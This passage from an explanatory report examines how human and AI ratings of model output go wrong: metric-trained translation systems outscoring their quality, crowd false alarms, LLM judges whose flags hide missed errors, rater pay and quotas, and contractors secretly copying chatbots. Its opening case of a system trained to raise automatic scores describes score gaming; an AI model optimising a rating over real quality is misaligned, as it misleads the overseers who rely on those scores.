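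WMT also planned to have people judge nearly all the systems in 2026, instead of using automatic scores to exclude the weaker ones. In 2025, the system Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human raters ranked it lower. The organisers suspect this was because its developers had trained it on similar automatic scores, which would be another case of training that raises a rating more than it raises quality.

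Automatic scores can also miss errors that any speaker of the language would notice. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used such scores to choose the best of several translations for each of 3,277 documents. About 145 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language, such as fluent Russian instead of Kazakh.

### When marks are false alarms

Crowd workers didn't mark errors in Freitag's study, so it can't show whether marking makes up for a lack of expertise. *Real-World Summarization*, the study of hotel summaries mentioned earlier, suggests that it doesn't. In that study, 124 crowd workers compared short summaries with the hotel descriptions they came from and highlighted anything incorrect, misleading or impossible to check against the description. Experts then examined 60 of the marked passages, 20 of each type, and found no error in 32 of them. Only two of the 60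 were serious enough that a customer would probably demand compensation.

False alarms were more common when the descriptions were long. The researchers suspect that raters marked a fact as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the description, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. In this task, marking a passage could be less work than approving it, because the rater could then stop looking for the supporting sentence. The translation raters could save effort by marking nothing, so the same motive can lead to misses in one task and false alarms in another.

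Training a model on such marks would penalise many correct statements. One remedy is to select raters more carefully. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) hired only crowd workers who had done well on a qualification task. They found that language models made marking errors at about the same rate as these workers, at a fraction of the cost.

### Reviewing only what a model has flagged

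If a model can mark errors about as well as a crowd worker, people can review its marks instead of searching the whole text. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) used this design to check the work of AI agents that handle customer requests or analyse data. Language model judges went through each agent's work step by step, flagging errors and explaining them. Three experienced data scientists then labelled each flag as right, as right about the place but wrong about the reason, or as a false alarm.

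The reviewers took about 20 minutes to review an agent's attempt at a customer service task and 30 minutes for a data analysis task. Pisupati and colleagues cite about two hours for annotating a full attempt on another coding benchmark. The reviewers also agreed well with one another, probably in part because they were all judging the same flagged steps. They accepted the location of about 88% of the best judge's flags and the reasoning behind about 65%.

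The 88% is the share of flags that pointed to a real error, not the share of errors the judge flagged. Suppose a judge flags 50 steps and reviewers accept 44 of them. If the agents made 50 errors, the judge caught 88% of them, but if they made 440, it caught 10%. The reviewers would give the same labels in both cases. They could see the unflagged steps, but their task was to label the flags, and they skipped any attempt without one. Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge that the design favours precision over recall.

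This limitation matters if a developer uses the labels to train a better judge, which is one of the uses Pisupati and colleagues suggest. Human reviewers could accept every flag from a judge that marks only the ten most obvious errors, making it appear perfect. They won't necessarily add the errors it missed, since programmers who edited an AI's draft critique seldom added problems they had found themselves.

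To estimate how many errors the judge missed, people would also have to check a random sample of the unflagged steps. If there are 2,000 of these and people find six errors in a sample of 200, the judge probably missed about 60 errors. It caught 44, so its detection rate would be 44 out of 104, or 42%. Because the estimate rests on only six errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 67%. It could be even lower, because the people checking the sample would miss some errors too.

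## Pay, quotas and shortcuts in commercial rating work

Some of the people who rated answers from Bard, the Google chatbot now called Gemini, had three minutes for each answer. By comparison, the data scientists who reviewed AI agents for Pisupati and colleagues spent 20 to 30 minutes on each attempt. The three-minute figure comes from *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), which drew on documents that workers shared with Bloomberg and on interviews with contractors.

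The documents that give the three-minute deadline also show how little checking Google asked for. Raters were supposed to make sure that answers contained nothing inaccurate or misleading, but they could rely on what they already knew or a quick web search, and they didn't need to do a "rigorous fact check" to judge helpfulness. In one example, an answer about Michael Jackson dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the guidelines treated as a minor mistake. A rater could therefore notice the wrong date and still give the answer a good rating, as SAT readers could with a wrong date in an essay.

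Workers described pay as low as $14 an hour, minimal training, and having to rate answers about medication doses and state laws that they had no expertise to judge. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for the contractor Appen, told Alba that an automated system flagged people for taking too long. Google disputed this and said that Appen handled performance reviews. It also said that some workers may have been rating tone or presentation, that ratings did not directly affect its models' output, and that it had other ways to improve accuracy. Google surely did have other ways, but the lack of a direct effect does not mean the ratings had no influence, because ratings in RLHF always act indirectly, through the reward model.

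The more recent *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025. Median pay was $15 an hour. Of the 69% who had a target time for each task, more than half thought it was often too short for accurate work. Forty-six percent said that, at least several times a week, they got tasks they weren't trained for. The survey is better evidence that these conditions exist than of how common they are, because the organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks and probably reached a disproportionate number of unhappy workers.

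AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that Google changed its policy in late 2024. It had previously encouraged raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but now encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. Under the new policy, a rater who doesn't understand the chemistry in an answer will end up rating only its layout and grammar.

Some of this work goes to specialists. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) reports that Google's contract workforce has included "super raters" with advanced degrees since 2023, and that more than 200 contract raters lost their jobs without warning in 2025. Freelancers on one OpenAI project earn at least $50 an hour, according to a Business Insider report quoted in beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, but they write material about their occupations to train ChatGPT rather than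 rate its answers.

### What six minutes of checking costs

Suppose a rater earns $1 per answer and takes three minutes to read each one. A rater who only reads finishes 20 answers an hour and earns $20. Spending another six minutes checking each answer reduces earnings to $6.67 an hour.

Each check therefore costs the rater $2 in lost earnings. If one answer in ten is wrong and a check catches 60% of errors, then under the cost-benefit rule for checking, the rater needs a bonus of about $33 per error found to break even. If the developer improves the chatbot until one answer in a hundred is wrong, the break-even bonus rises to about $333.

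Hourly pay removes this penalty only if the employer pays for all the time worked. A worker for Telus, which supplies raters to Google, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a task with a five-minute allowance paid for five minutes even if it took ten. At $14 an hour, a rater who took ten minutes over every such task would earn $7 an hour. A former worker for Outlier, an AI training platform, described tasks that expired after an hour and then paid nothing. Both accounts come from workers, not company documents.

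A quota creates similar pressure without any deduction from pay. Suppose the rater earns $15 an hour and has to finish 12 answers an hour. Reading them takes 36 minutes, which leaves time for four six-minute checks. The rater loses no pay by doing those four, but doing a fifth means missing the quota and perhaps losing the job. If the rater picks the four answers at random and again catches 60% of the errors in them, the overall detection rate is 20%.

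Raters who don't know their quota can't count on even the four free checks. One contractor on Google projects described worrying, during a period of layoffs, about whether colleagues were working faster. If the slowest raters lose their jobs, every minute of checking carries some risk, and the pace needed to avoid being cut rises as everyone speeds up.

Irregular work may add to the problem. Two thirds of the survey's respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid for that time. A rater who doesn't know when the tasks will run out has a reason to do as many as possible in one sitting, and attention is more likely to lapse during a long sitting.

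### Whether money buys accuracy

In 2009, Mason and Watts found that crowd workers who earned more per task did more tasks but did not do them better. One possible reason, based on the arithmetic above, is that higher pay per answer also raises the earnings a rater gives up by checking. If the rate doubles from $1 to $2 an answer, a rater who spends six minutes on a check gives up $4 instead of $2.

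*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) describes a task where money did help. The researchers planted 20 spelling errors in an article of 500 to 700 words and paid 1,000 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdwork site, 50 cents each to proofread it. After accepting the job, some workers learned that they would get an extra $1 whatever they did. Others learned that they would get the $1 only if they found at least 75% of the errors that other workers found. Both groups found 1.3 more errors on average than workers who had no bonus.

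Paying raters up to three times as much raised the detection rate by a modest 6.5 percentage points. The conditional bonus costs less because not everyone earns it.

It is less obvious why the unconditional bonus worked. Workers on Mechanical Turk always face some risk of rejection, which costs them the payment and damages their approval rating. Ho and colleagues think the bonus made workers more careful to avoid rejection because they had more money at stake. To test this, the researchers promised some workers payment for finding a single error. Among workers without a bonus, those who got this promise found 1.5 fewer errors than those who didn't, so fear of rejection had about as much effect as the extra dollar. The researchers suggest that Mason and Watts saw no such effect because their instructions may have given workers a clearer idea of how much work was enough.

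The proofreaders responded to uncertainty by looking harder for errors, but commercial raters could respond differently. In the union survey, 86% said the standards for staying in good standing were somewhat or very unclear. Commercial raters often have a timer in front of them, and someone who is unsure how the employer judges accuracy may concentrate on speed.

A bonus apparently has to be large enough for workers to care about, but beyond that a larger one may add little. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports that the size of the bonus alone changed neither effort nor quality, although both rose or fell when the bonus changed from one task to the next. Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus in that study was four times the base pay, and that every worker was offered one. In another study they discuss, a bonus of 3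 cents on top of 30 cents made little difference.

Paying raters more also can't help if extra effort doesn't improve their work. Ho and colleagues compared four tasks and found that bonuses improved results only on those where people who spent longer also did better. Bonuses are more likely to help raters catch misspellings than wrong drug doses, because most people recognise a misspelling once they look carefully but wouldn't recognise a wrong dose.

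An AI developer could run the same test by planting errors in chatbot answers and recording how long each rater takes. If slower raters find no more errors than faster ones, a bonus would probably be wasted, and the developer should first look for better-qualified raters or give them better tools. If slower raters find more, the case for a bonus is stronger but not certain, since they may be more careful people.

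### Test items with known answers

An employer can pay for accuracy only if it knows which ratings are accurate. Employers commonly mix in test items whose answers they already know and score raters on those. If the test items look like ordinary work, raters have a reason to check everything. One Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that his employer graded raters every week with quality-control tasks.

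The penalty for failing a test has to be large to make checking every answer worthwhile for a rater. Suppose one answer in 50 is a test item with a planted error, a check catches 60% of errors, and each check costs the rater $2 in lost work. Checking every answer is then worthwhile only if failing a test costs the rater more than about $167. Nobody would accept a fine that large for a job that pays $1, but a suspension can easily cost as much. At the survey's medians of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week, a week without work costs $435. About 31% of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay, though often for reasons they never learned.

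Test items reward only the checking that the employer can already score. If the planted errors are all wrong dates, raters learn to look up dates but gain nothing by following a long argument to the end. Easy tests are also a poor measure of how well raters catch subtle errors. The crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues almost always marked down answers that responded to the wrong request, yet they missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers.

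Even careful raters can fail when the gold labels used to score them contain errors. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told the survey's organisers that the company expected 97% accuracy. If 5% of an employer's gold labels are wrong, a perfect rater scores 95% and misses that target, while a rater who makes the same mistakes as whoever wrote the labels scores 100%. Raters who want to keep their jobs are then better off guessing what the employer expects than finding out what is true. The former Outlier worker, an expert in business, described being marked down by a reviewer who had no such expertise. Managers suggested that the worker do more tasks to raise their average instead of appealing.

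The conditional bonus for proofreaders had a similar weakness. It depended on the errors that other workers had found, so proofreaders earned no bonus for catching an error that everyone else had missed.

An employer could instead pick a small random sample of ordinary ratings and have an expert check those answers in full. If the expert earns $50 an hour and spends half an hour on each, auditing 2% of the answers adds an average of 50 cents per answer. Raters would then have a reason to look for any error the expert might find, including kinds the employer had not thought to plant, but not for errors the expert would miss.

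### Raters who use AI

A rater can also save time by asking a chatbot to do the work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several possible answers. A second article by Cox for 404 Media, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), reports that some of OpenAI's contractors had lost their jobs for using AI.

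According to one internal document, OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. Another bans contractors who review other people's work from using AI, including writing aids such as Grammarly. It also tells these reviewers not to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and not to tell a contractor what made them suspicious.

One contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that doing so was the fastest way to get fired. Another admitted using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors he interviewed, said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

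We can't tell from these accounts what share of ratings come from AI, and the number of people caught would be a poor way to estimate it. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. The first two signs appear only in written comments. A contractor who asks a chatbot which answer is better, waits a few minutes and selects that answer shows none of these signs.

A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Random choices, like careless votes on Chatbot Arena, weaken the signal without favouring a particular kind of error. Deliberately bad choices do the same, but one rater who always picks the worse answer weakens the signal as much as two who choose at random.

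Secret use of AI can do more harm because many raters may rely on the same chatbot. Suppose three people rate each answer, and the employer investigates if any of them reports an error. If each person works alone and misses a certain error 40% of the time, independently of the others, all three miss it 6.4% of the time. If all three instead follow a chatbot that misses the error 20% of the time and gives everyone the same verdict, they all miss it 20% of the time.

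| Raters who copy the chatbot | Chance that all three miss the error |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| One | 3.2% |
| Two | 8% |
| Three | 20% |

If one of the three raters copies the chatbot, the employer is less likely to miss the error, because the chatbot is better than a person at catching errors and its misses are independent of the other two raters'. But if all three copy it, the employer is three times as likely to miss the error as with no AI, and is paying three people for the chatbot's one answer. The raters also agree perfectly, which an employer could mistake for a sign of quality.

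The harm is greater if the chatbot resembles the model that wrote the answer. A model that wrote a false claim because of something it had learned may well approve that claim when a rater asks about it. The developer also loses a way to test AI judges. If the supposedly human ratings came from a chatbot, high agreement between an AI judge and the raters may only mean that two similar models agree.

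A complete ban on AI also has a drawback, since AI critiques helped the code reviewers in OpenAI's own study report more of the serious problems. But the researchers knew which reviewers had used a critique. A developer could keep track in the same way by letting raters use AI openly after they have recorded their own verdict, and keeping both verdicts. The pay would have to cover the time for both, or raters would have a reason to ask the chatbot first.
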